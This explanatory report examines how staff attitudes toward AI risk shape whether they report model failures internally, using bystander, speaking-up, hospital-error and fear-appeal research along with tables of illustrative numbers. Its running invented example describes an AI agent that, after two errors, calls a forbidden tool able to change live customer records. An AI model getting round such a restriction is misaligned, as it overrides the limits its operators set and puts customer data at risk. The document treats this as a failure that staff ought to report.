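# How staff attitudes toward AI risk affect whether they report model failures internally

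## What reporting a model failure involves, and where an attitude can change it

The people who build, test or use an AI system are often the first to see it misbehave, and others learn of it only if those people speak up. A *model failure* here means an AI system doing something that its developer or user did not intend and would object to, from giving a wrong answer to escaping a test environment. Making an *internal report* means telling someone in the same organisation who could act on the failure. Staff who work with AI disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Some think the danger is mostly hype, while others think it is so large that nothing they do could matter. The question is whether people in either group report failures less than colleagues who take the risk seriously and think action helps. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, so any answer has to come from research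 on related questions and from documented cases that show who said what.

In an invented case, an engineer at a software company reads the log of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task on its own by calling other software (its "tools"). The agent was told to clean up a test database without using one tool, which can change live customer records. According to the log, the agent got two errors from the permitted tool and then called the forbidden one. It finished the job, and no customer data changed. It is 5:50 p.m., and nobody else has opened the log.

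The engineer might have a *dismissive attitude*, believing that AI risk is mostly hype and that odd model behaviour is an ordinary bug. This engineer would assume that someone set a permission incorrectly, fix it and go home. An engineer with an *overwhelmed attitude* believes that AI risk is grave and that nothing one person does will change it. This engineer sees at once what the log might mean but doubts that filing a ticket would help. An engineer with a *concerned attitude* believes that the risk is serious and that their own actions can reduce it, and so has the strongest reasons of the three to report the behaviour before leaving.

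*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines *upward voice* as voluntarily passing suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation, and *silence* as withholding them. By this definition the dismissive engineer is not silent, because withholding is deliberate and this engineer saw nothing to report. A staff survey question such as "Have you ever kept a concern to yourself?" would therefore identify the overwhelmed engineer but miss the dismissive one.

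Morrison's later review, *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (2022), still treats voice as informal, discretionary and internal to the organisation. A report may then be *escalated*, meaning that someone passes it up to people with the authority to stop or change something. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how incentives to report good news at each level of management can leave senior managers with only a small fraction of what they need to know. *Whistleblowing* means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, which in AI mostly means regulators, legislators or the press after internal routes have failed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) traced 30 well-known whistleblowers across 15 industries and found that half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83%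 made their last one outside it.

### Five steps between seeing and reporting

In the 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied why witnesses to an emergency often fail to help. They proposed that a bystander has to go through a sequence of steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists as follows: noticing the event, interpreting it as an emergency, accepting responsibility, deciding what to do, and doing it. A bystander can stop at any step. According to Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology*, bystanders may be in a hurry, take their cue from others who are doing nothing, assume someone else will act, lack the skill to help, or worry about danger and embarrassment.

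Adapted to the engineer and the log, the steps are these:

1. **Notice the event.** The engineer has to read the right lines of the log.
2. **Judge it reportable.** A forbidden tool call has to look like something others should know about.
3. **Take it as one's own job.** The agent belongs to another team, perhaps, and that team has the same log.
4. **Expect a report to help.** Researchers call this *perceived impact*, how far a person expects that speaking up will change anything.
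5. **Feel safe making it.** This depends partly on *psychological safety*, which Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. In plainer words, nobody will punish a person for speaking up or hold it against them.

The first three steps are adapted from Latané and Darley's, which were written for emergencies, and the last keeps the worries they put at the end. Perceived impact replaces their "know what to do". This omits a possible obstacle, because people at AI companies do not always know what to do. Many insiders interviewed for the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. However, beliefs about AI risk have no obvious bearing on whether someone knows where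 to report, and they may well affect whether reporting seems worthwhile.

Dismissing AI risk should affect reporting at the judging step. The nearest evidence is in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where "RAI" means "responsible AI". The researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation trying to get its data scientists to consider harms such as bias and privacy violations. When asked about possible concerns after several project meetings, one data scientist immediately said there were none. Another skipped the fairness and validation parts of a template and filled in only what her immediate task needed. The researchers then showed 29 practitioners short, surprising stories of harm involving the practitioners' own systems. Compared with people who read blander stories, these practitioners spent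 ten times more time looking for harms and found five times as many new categories of harm.

So a concrete example can change the judgement. This fits an argument in *An Intuitive Model of Bystander Responses to Workplace Mistreatment* that bystanders may fail to step in because they have no mental prototype to match the event against, not because they are unwilling. An engineer who has never heard of an agent working around a restriction has nothing to compare the log with. But Nahar and colleagues studied harms that people could imagine in a planning exercise, not reports of failures that had happened. Indifference to ethics paperwork is also milder than the belief that AI risk is hype.

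Feeling overwhelmed should matter later in the process, when staff judge whether a report would have any impact and whether it is safe to make one. UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, cites work by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan in which feeling powerless increased silence and an open listener reduced it. In 40–83% of Beri and Baker's cases the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report, and in 43–83% the whistleblower feared retaliation. The ranges are wide because the sources left 13 cases unclear on doubt and 12 on fear. All 30 people reported anyway, so the sample shows that such doubts do not stop everyone, but not how many others they stopped. Insiders at AI companies also told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that a report might achieve nothing or make work harder, and one expected subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

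### The example in numbers

Failure at any step ends the process, so the chance of a report is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the person passed the one before. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the steps combine, and are not estimates.

| Engineer | Notices | Judges it reportable | Takes it as own job | Expects it to help | Feels safe | Chance of a report |
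|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Overwhelmed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9% |
| Concerned | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 32% |
| Dismissive, with a written trigger | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 32% |
| Overwhelmed, with a written trigger | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9% |
| Overwhelmed, with visible follow-up | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 21% |

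Even the concerned engineer stays silent about two times in three, because reporting takes five steps and, although each is fairly likely, completing all five is not. The dismissive engineer and the overwhelmed engineer are almost equally likely to report, despite holding opposite beliefs, so a manager who hears nothing cannot tell which of the two they have.

The remedies affect the two engineers differently. An *escalation trigger* is a written rule that staff must report a given model behaviour upward, whatever they think of it. In this case it might cover any call to a forbidden tool. The rule removes the engineer's opinion from the judging step, which raises the dismissive engineer's chance of reporting from 7% to 32%. It doesn't help the overwhelmed engineer, who already thought the log reportable. Visible follow-up, which lets staff see what became of earlier reports, raises the overwhelmed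 engineer's perceived impact from 0.3 to 0.7 and their chance of reporting from 9% to 21%. The remaining gap to 32% is entirely due to that engineer feeling less safe about reporting.

Raising the probability of one step from *p* to 1 multiplies the overall probability of a report by 1/*p*. For the dismissive engineer, making the judging step certain would multiply the overall probability by five, and no other step would multiply it by more than about 1.4. For the overwhelmed engineer, the factor is 3.3 for perceived impact and 1.7 for safety. Money spent on a step that is already likely would therefore do little to increase reporting.

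A jump from 0.2 to 0.9 probably overstates the effect of written rules. At the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, data scientists did only the minimum when their managers asked directly, and a person who finds a rule silly can read it narrowly. The 0.6 for the overwhelmed engineer's sense of safety is also less certain than the 0.3. Dread about AI in general might make a person more timid with a manager, or it might make an awkward conversation seem trivial. Experiments on fear provide only indirect evidence about this.

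In Latané and Darley's 1968 experiment, according to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, personality and background had little influence on willingness to help, and the number of other people present mattered much more. This is a reason to be cautious about explaining silence by staff attitudes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five dismissive engineers read the same log. If each decided independently, the chance that at least one reports would be 1 − (1 − 0.0706)⁵, or about 31%, the same as for one concerned engineer working alone. Now suppose each assumes one of the other four will deal with it, so that the chance of seeing it as their own job falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Each engineer's chance of reporting drops to 2%, and the chance of at least one report drops to about 10%. Sharing the log has then cut the chance of a report by about two thirds without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

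### A view of AI and a judgement about one log

The 0.2 is too low for many sceptics, because believing that AI risk is hype is separate from believing that this log is unremarkable. A person can find talk of AI catastrophe ridiculous and still take bugs very seriously. If an agent called a tool it should not have called, that person would file a ticket, as they would for any other software fault. Health professionals surveyed for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* reasoned the same way. They saw AI as a tool like any other and agreed that users need to report faulty tools. With 0.9 in the judging column for such a sceptic, the chance of a report is 32%, even without a trigger.

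Attitude may still affect where a report goes. The sceptic files a ticket for "wrong permission on database tool", and whoever maintains permissions corrects it and closes the ticket. The concerned engineer reports that an agent went around a restriction after an error, and asks whether other agents do the same. Both are internal reports, but only the second is likely to reach anyone who could halt the agent's use elsewhere. A general attitude might therefore affect escalation even where it doesn't change the number of reports.

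The same gap between general and particular beliefs applies to the overwhelmed attitude. Someone can believe that no individual can alter the course of AI without believing that a team lead will ignore a permissions problem. The powerlessness in the research by Morrison, See and Pan concerns an employee's standing at work, not humanity's future. For the 0.3 to be right, despair about the course of AI must also lower people's expectations of what reporting a specific problem will achieve. It may do so, but nobody has shown that it does.

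Taking the risk seriously also does not guarantee that a person will complete the remaining steps. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on top of existing AI models and surveyed 86 practitioners. Developers were generally well aware of possible failures, but what they did about them was often inadequate, especially in the early stages of preparing a project and choosing a model. The main difficulty they described was a lack of concrete guidelines and policies. The study concerns preventing failures, so it offers little evidence about reporting them, but it is a reason not to assume that people who are concerned will act.

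### When a departure becomes normal

Staff who don't dismiss AI risk can also stop seeing a failure as something to report. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way people come to accept repeated departures from the rules because nothing bad has happened yet. Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, because of a problem with the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had found O-ring problems on earlier flights and added a heat-resistant putty as a further seal. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Reviewers compared the latest evidence with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding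 to lower it.

Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but she told Times Higher Education that what she first took for violations turned out to be entirely consistent with NASA's rules. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes engineers and managers together arriving at a view that let them carry on "as if nothing was wrong". She therefore treats the launch as a disastrous mistake, not as misconduct. Some engineers warned about low temperatures before the flight, but they lacked the data to persuade managers that launching was unsafe.

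The engineer with the log is in a similar position if this is the eighth such log and the first seven led to nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each log that leads to nothing makes the engineer a fifth less likely to judge the next one reportable. For the concerned engineer, that probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.19 after seven logs. The chance of a report falls from 32% to 7%, which is where the dismissive engineer began. Someone who saw only the response to the eighth log might well conclude that the concerned engineer thinks AI risk is hype.

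### How much direct evidence there is

No published study appears to record what staff believe about AI risk and then track which of them report model failures. Several come close, but each falls short in a different way.

The closest evidence is a survey of 109 staff in a Romanian hospital and university network by Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*. It measured how confident people felt about explaining, documenting and reporting an error made by clinical AI, which doesn't show whether they would report one. Those more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves legally were somewhat less confident (correlation −0.27, 95% interval −0.44 to −0.09). A group of 29 whom the researchers labelled "Unprepared Skeptics" had the lowest confidence. Only 17% of them had ever witnessed an AI error or near miss,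 against almost half of the other respondents. This could mean that sceptics fail to recognise errors, as we would expect from the five steps, but the group also used AI least, so they had fewer chances to see one. Their scepticism meant low trust in AI systems, which is close to the opposite of thinking the dangers overblown.

Other surveys measure something other than reporting, or don't compare people by their attitude to AI risk. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First*, asked 2,257 employees of a consulting firm about psychological safety and AI, but the outcome was whether they used AI tools. *Why Hide AI Use?* links anxiety about AI to people keeping quiet about their own use of it. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), about a quarter of the software practitioners who had seen ethical issues in their software felt they could rarely or never intervene. That survey compared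 respondents by gender and other demographics, but did not ask for their views on AI risk.

Researchers could test this directly by asking staff about their beliefs, planting the same failure in everyone's logs some weeks later, and counting the reports. If the invented figures were roughly right, about 36 people in each group would be enough to distinguish a 7% reporting rate from a 32% one, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Distinguishing the dismissive group's 7% from the overwhelmed group's 9% would take nearly 2,900 in each group. To learn why people in either group didn't report, the researchers would also have to ask them at which step they stopped.

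## Hospital drug errors and the research on speaking up

A direct test would need a count of failures that doesn't depend on who reports them. Hospital researchers came close in the early 1990s, when they counted drug errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) begins with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed that the bag hanging by the bed held lidocaine instead of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care between the prescription and the nurse's discovery.

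Edmondson wanted to know whether some groups of staff catch such errors better than others. She expected units with good leadership and good working relationships to have fewer errors. She studied eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have. Nurses, physicians and pharmacists rated their unit and its nurse manager in a separate survey, which 159 of 289 people returned.

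Detected error rates across the eight units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days, and units with better ratings tended to have higher rates. The correlation between detected errors and the quality of relationships in the unit was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

### Why better-led units showed more errors

Either the good units made more mistakes, or more of their mistakes were discovered. Edmondson favours the second explanation, partly because of what she found when she split the errors by how the investigators had learned of them.

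| Errors counted | Correlation with the manager's coaching | Correlation with the manager's direction setting |
|---|---|---|
| All detected errors | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Known only from voluntary reports | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Also found by chart review | 0.31 | 0.41 |

If well-led units had simply made more mistakes, the correlation between leadership and errors should be about as strong in the charts as in the voluntary reports. It was 0.31 in the charts and 0.79 in the reports, but with only eight units, the gap could be due to chance. The rough 95% intervals are −0.5 to 0.8 for the charts and 0.2 to 0.96 for the reports.

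Other checks support the same conclusion. Bad reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to the ratings. If well-led units had just kept better records, they might have recorded more of these reactions too. When Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, the association between ratings and error rates became slightly stronger. A second researcher, who had seen neither the surveys nor the error counts, spent time in each unit and ranked all eight on how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine, managers in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

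In her later paper, Edmondson quotes a nurse who said that mistakes are serious because the drugs are toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". For this nurse, believing the drugs were dangerous was a reason to report mistakes. But a nurse elsewhere in the same hospital, who presumably also handled dangerous drugs, said that people there were blamed for mistakes.

### What a count of reports measures

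A unit that makes *E* errors and reveals a share *q* of them will record *E* × *q* errors. The total alone is not enough to work out either number. If all eight units had made errors equally often, *q* would have had to vary tenfold, which is hard to believe when investigators were reading the charts every day, so some of the variation in recorded errors probably came from real differences in error rates. Edmondson wrote that the study could not separate actual errors from detected ones, and she treats the idea that open units make fewer mistakes as speculation.

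Research on workplace accidents gives some idea of how much *q* can vary. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites work by the psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues. They found that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported in organisations with a poor safety climate, and 47% in those with a good one. If two firms each had 100 injuries, the one with the poor climate would record 19 and the one with the good climate 53, so the firm with the good climate would look nearly three times as dangerous.

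Probst and Graso (2013), in *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, surveyed 212 copper miners in the southwestern United States. The miners had an average of 2.84 accidents each and reported 0.49, so about 83% of accidents were never reported to the company. Those who felt more pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer. Miners with a positive attitude to reporting had fewer accidents but were more likely to report the ones they had. A positive attitude thus lowered *E* and raised *q*, so the number of reports could have moved in either direction.

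People fail to report accidents even when reporting would protect them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed 872 nurses at an infectious disease hospital in China. Over twelve months the nurses had 747 exposures, such as needle injuries, and reported only half of them, although a report could lead to testing and treatment for HIV or hepatitis B. Among nurses who reported every exposure, 31% had most recently been exposed to a patient already known to be infected, compared with 18% of those who left some unreported. So nurses may report more readily when the danger is plain. About 42% of all the nurses knew the reporting procedure only vaguely or not at all, and exposed nurses with this gap were 1.56 times as likely to under-report. The five steps used for the engineer with the log don't include knowing how to report,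 and this result suggests that the omission matters.

If one team at an AI company files twenty reports about its agents and another files two, the second team may have better agents, or its staff may be missing failures or not reporting them. Someone outside both teams could estimate *E* directly by reading a random sample of each team's logs. Rewarding the team with fewer reports would give everyone a reason to lower *q*.

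### Psychological safety in 51 teams

In 1999, Edmondson turned the idea of a climate in which people can discuss mistakes into something a survey could measure. She studied a manufacturer of office furniture with about 5,000 employees, where 427 members of 51 teams completed her questionnaire. It measures psychological safety with seven statements, which respondents rate from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". In paraphrase, they are:

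1. The team often holds a mistake against the person who made it.
2. Members can raise problems and difficult issues.
3. Members sometimes reject people for being different.
4. Taking a risk in this team is safe.
5. Asking other members for help is hard.
6. Nobody here would deliberately undermine my work.
7. The team values and uses my particular skills.

Agreement with the first, third and fifth statements lowers the team's score. Members of the same team tended to give similar answers. Roughly 39% of the variation in scores was between teams, even though everyone worked for the same company. An AI company can therefore have one team that is afraid to speak up and another that is not, and a company-wide average would hide the difference.

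Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in team members' ratings of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, which includes seeking feedback, testing assumptions and talking about errors. When managers outside the team did the rating, the figure was 35%, which is still large and less open to the objection that cheerful people rate everything highly. However, none of the questions measured how many errors people reported, and the second safety statement nearly describes the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

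Edmondson had also expected a second belief to matter, namely that the team could do something useful with what people told it. This resembles perceived impact. She measured it through *team efficacy*. Once she accounted for psychological safety, efficacy did not help explain members' ratings and helped only a little to explain managers' ratings. The efficacy questions were about whether the team could reach its goals, though, and an engineer can think the team is excellent and still expect a ticket about an agent to go unread. The overwhelmed engineer's doubts may therefore still matter.

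### Voice, silence and whether speaking up changes anything

Perceived impact is a much better predictor in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021). They argue that voice and silence come from separate systems of motivation. One drives people to approach things they want, which includes speaking up in the hope of improving something. The other steers people away from threats, so they keep quiet to protect themselves. Even warning about a danger counts as approach behaviour, since the speaker takes a personal risk to help the group.

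Their first study was a meta-analysis of 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice and about 12,500 for silence. The correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, so how often people speak up predicts little about how much they hold back. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the model could predict, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and impact for 11%. These are shares of the predicted variation, so they show which factor matters more but not how strongly either affects behaviour. The researchers then followed employees for six months and found the same pattern.

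*When is silence golden*, another meta-analysis, used different measures and found a similar split, in which autonomy mattered a great deal for voice and psychological safety for silence.

For a single log, voice and silence are opposites, because a person either reports it or doesn't. Over months, the same person can do both, raising ten small bugs but keeping quiet about the failure that would embarrass a director. That person scores high on both voice and silence, while the dismissive engineer could score low on both. An overwhelmed engineer who expects no result is likely to speak up less, and making it safer to speak up on the team would mostly reduce what they hold back out of fear.

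Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, found that people who offer ideas tend to have higher job performance, while people who point out problems tend to have lower performance. Managers may give lower ratings to people who bring bad news, or people who are struggling may run into more problems. Either way, a model failure is a problem, so the research on "voice" in general probably overstates how well someone who reports one will fare. Chamberlin and colleagues also found that felt responsibility stood out among the attitudes that predict voice. An engineer reading another team's log may feel little responsibility for what it shows, whatever they think about AI.

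### From a wrong drug to an odd log

Most of this research concerns events that people already recognise as errors. The nurse could check the bag of lidocaine against the prescription. An AI agent's call to a forbidden tool is similar, because somebody wrote down that the tool was off limits. But an agent might also finish its task and leave itself a strange note about how to avoid errors next time. There is no written standard to check the note against, so an investigator counting errors would not know whether to include it.

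An engineer who reports an AI agent's failure may expose nobody to blame, whereas a nurse who reports her own error exposes herself. Hospital research on failures that are nobody's fault suggests that this difference may not make reporting much easier. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) separates errors from "problems", such as missing supplies or information. Tucker observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals known for good nursing. They met a failure about once an hour, and most of these were problems, which are much less threatening to talk about than mistakes. Yet in 93% of cases the nurses found a quick fix and carried on. They did more in only 7% of cases, and that figure includes times when they simply told someone remotely able to help.

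The nurses were busy, and their profession admired people who coped alone. An engineer who corrects an AI agent's permission at 5:50 p.m. and goes home without reporting it is also coping alone, and need not fear AI risk or hold it in contempt to do so. Reporting the problem may also expose others to blame, if a colleague set the permission or a manager approved the agent's release.

The closest evidence about dismissive staff comes from sailors. *Safety underreporting during naval operations* (2024) found that the strongest predictor of failing to report a safety issue was the number of safety events, followed by non-compliant attitudes to safety rules in the individual and the crew. The first result may partly reflect that a person with more incidents has more chances to leave one out. The second supports the idea that dismissing risk reduces reporting, though a sailor can dismiss the rules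 and still believe the sea is dangerous.

A systematic review of 20 studies, *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, likewise found that people's reasons for not reporting included believing an injury was minor or "part of the job" and fearing or distrusting what would follow. Its results for safety climate were inconsistent, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 81% and 47% above.

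### How much of this is cause and effect

Most of these studies ask the same people about their workplace and their own behaviour, often at a single moment. Someone who dislikes their manager may both describe the team as unsafe and remember more unreported accidents. The hospital study partly avoids this problem because outsiders counted the errors, but it had only eight units. In the six-month study by Sherf and colleagues, earlier voice and silence did not predict later feelings of safety or impact, so speaking up does not seem to have produced those beliefs. Something else, such as a new manager, could still have changed both the beliefs and how much people spoke up.

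Two experiments, with 654 participants in total, offer firmer evidence about impact. People who repeatedly failed to influence a situation by speaking up became less likely to use new chances to speak, and felt more helpless. Ignored tickets could plausibly lead to an overwhelmed attitude in the same way, but the experiments are not evidence of the reverse.

None of the studies described here randomly assigned real teams to a change that made speaking up safer and then counted the failures they reported. The closest case is a policy change at a children's hospital group in Minneapolis, where staff were at first reluctant to believe that medical errors might be a problem. The chief operating officer introduced blame-free reporting and set out which conduct would still be punished. She asked the doubters whether everything in their unit that week had been as safe as it could have been, instead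 of arguing with them, and nurses, doctors and pharmacists began coming to her office to offer help. There was no comparison hospital, so nobody can tell whether the policy or her question had more effect.

The question may matter more for people who see nothing to report. Psychological safety could still help them indirectly, because in an open team they would hear colleagues discuss odd logs and learn what one looks like. But its direct effect should depend on whether a person has recognised a failure. CybSafe's *Job insecurity and accident under-reporting* summarises a study of 1,349 employees in the United States and Italy in which under-reporting rose with job insecurity. Employees with little job insecurity reported almost all their accidents. Injured people usually know they are hurt, so little stops them from reporting once they no longer fear for their jobs, but staff who read logs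 may not know that a model has failed.

The invented figures for the three engineers show how large the difference could be. Suppose all three work in a frightening team, where the chance of feeling safe enough to report is 0.4, and a new manager raises it to 0.9. Each becomes 2.25 times as likely to report. The concerned engineer goes from 14% to 32%, or about 18 more reports per hundred such logs. The overwhelmed engineer goes from 6% to 14%, or about eight more, and the dismissive engineer goes from 3% to 7%, or four more. A dismissive engineer who was never afraid would add none. A company that makes its teams safer should therefore expect most of the new reports to come from people who had been holding something back, and few from those who say they have never seen anything worth reporting.

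## Experiments on fear, dismissal and trust in machines

Research on speaking up mostly concerns what people expect to happen if they raise a problem. Research on health campaigns is more relevant to the three engineers, because it examines how people's actions depend on how large a danger seems and whether they think they can do anything about it. The experiments use *fear appeals*, messages that describe a danger and usually recommend a way to avoid it. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte set out the *extended parallel process model*, a theory of how people respond to these messages. Earlier theories explained why more frightening messages often led to more action, but not why some had the opposite effect.

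### Judging the threat, then the remedy

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that people make about a risk. They first judge the threat, based on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If they feel threatened, they then judge *efficacy*, which has two parts. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended action would work, and is close to perceived impact. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one could carry the action out.

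A person at risk of skin cancer who believes that sunscreen works, and that they can use it properly, will put some on. Witte calls this *danger control*. A person who thinks it is too late for sunscreen can only manage their fear, and may refuse to think about cancer, deny being at risk or resent the warning as manipulation. This is *fear control*. In Witte's model, the perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy, their belief that they can protect themselves, determines whether they control the danger or the fear.

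The switch can be sudden. Danger control lasts as long as people's sense of efficacy outweighs their sense of threat. If their sense of efficacy is moderate and their sense of threat keeps growing, people do more and more about the threat until it seems insurmountable, and then they give up. An engineer could therefore report odd logs diligently for a year, then stop after reading some alarming forecasts, even though the company's reporting system had not changed.

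The public response to radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, shows what happens when people never get past the first judgement. In 1988 US officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded. They underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own homes had less than average. Making the test easier would have made little difference, because they saw no reason to use it.

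Telling people more about a danger can also fail to answer their questions. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity.

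### The three engineers in Witte's model

The dismissive engineer sees little threat and does nothing. The concerned engineer sees a serious threat and a useful response, so they report the log. The overwhelmed engineer sees a serious threat but no useful response, and the model predicts that they will avoid or deny the threat.

That prediction complicates the earlier invented figures, which assumed that the overwhelmed engineer was as likely as the concerned one to notice the log and judge it reportable. Someone who is avoiding the subject might not open the log. If that halves their chance of noticing the failure, from 0.8 to 0.4, their chance of reporting it falls from 9% to about 5%. Visible follow-up would then help more than the earlier figures suggested. If it restored the engineer's sense of efficacy, they might also start opening logs again, which would raise the chance of a report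 from 5% to 21%.

An overwhelmed engineer in denial would open the log and decide it is only a permissions bug, which is also what the dismissive engineer says. If denial halves the chance that the engineer judges the log reportable, the chance of a report is again about 5%, but now a written escalation trigger would help. A manager could not tell which engineer was overwhelmed and which was dismissive, even by asking them about the log.

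The model doesn't fit AI staff perfectly, because a report about an agent mostly protects other people and may disadvantage the reporter, whereas sunscreen protects the person who wears it.

### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Three meta-analyses have tested parts of this theory, and their results differ on what happens to people who are frightened and see no way to act. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled more than 100 articles. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest, with 248 samples from 127 articles and 27,372 participants.

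The effect size *d* in the table is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At *d* = 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Effect of fear or threat | When efficacy was low or the message left it out |
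|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Correlation of 0.15 with behaviour, or *d* of about 0.30 | Strong threat still persuaded more than weak threat |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour only | *d* = 0.31 when efficacy was high | No detectable effect of threat |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | *d* = 0.29 | *d* = 0.21, against 0.43 with a statement about efficacy |

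None of the three found that frightened people with low efficacy did worse than less frightened people. The evidence for a backfire comes from defensive reactions to the message, such as denial. Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals increased both these reactions (correlation 0.20) and the recommended behaviour (0.15), and that people who reacted more defensively tended to change less. They advise health officials that strong fear appeals work only when paired with equally strong efficacy messages, and may otherwise boomerang. This advice goes further than their results, which showed no significant interaction between threat and efficacy, although they note that few studies were available to test for one.

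The analyses also lead to different predictions about whether the dismissive or the overwhelmed engineer should be less likely to act. The dismissive engineer resembles the people in these experiments who faced a low threat and had high efficacy, and the overwhelmed engineer resembles those who faced a high threat and had low efficacy. In Allen and Witte's data, the low-threat groups were the least persuaded, so the dismissive engineer should be less likely to act.

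Peters and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. People with high threat and high efficacy outperformed those with low threat and high efficacy (the "dismissive" group) by 0.31 and those with high threat and low efficacy (the "overwhelmed" group) by 0.71. Subtracting the figures puts the dismissive group ahead of the overwhelmed group by about 0.40. This estimate is rough because each figure averages several studies, and there were only six. But a single experiment with about 100 people in each of these two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

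Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they can't settle the matter because they compared messages with and without a statement about efficacy. Leaving out the statement doesn't make readers feel helpless. Witte points out that they fall back on past experience and existing beliefs, and most people told to floss or see a doctor know that they can. The figure of 0.21 therefore probably includes many readers who felt capable of acting, and it may overstate how the overwhelmed engineer would respond. In one experiment in their data, with 555 participants, the frightening message had almost no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (*d* = 0.81).

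All three analyses agree that fear works better alongside a remedy, which supports the guess that concerned staff report more than overwhelmed staff. Making a warning scarier is less promising, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in effect between moderate and high levels of fear (*d* = −0.05), though the 95% interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24. Fear had about twice the effect on actions people take once (0.43) as on actions they must repeat (0.21). An alarming staff briefing might therefore prompt someone to report a log already on their screen, but do less to make them read logs every day.

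### From health warnings to fear of AI

Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health. Another 13 concerned the environment or society, topics closer to AI risk. Their average effect was similar but uncertain (0.24, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.45). Many fear-appeal studies also don't measure whether people act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

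The experiments also test the effect of a message that people have usually just read, whereas an overwhelmed engineer may have believed for years that AI will end badly. Tannenbaum and colleagues stress that their results concern frightening messages, not fear itself, which only 71 of the samples measured. An anxious temperament, at least, seems to matter little, since Allen and Witte found that it had no effect on how persuaded people were.

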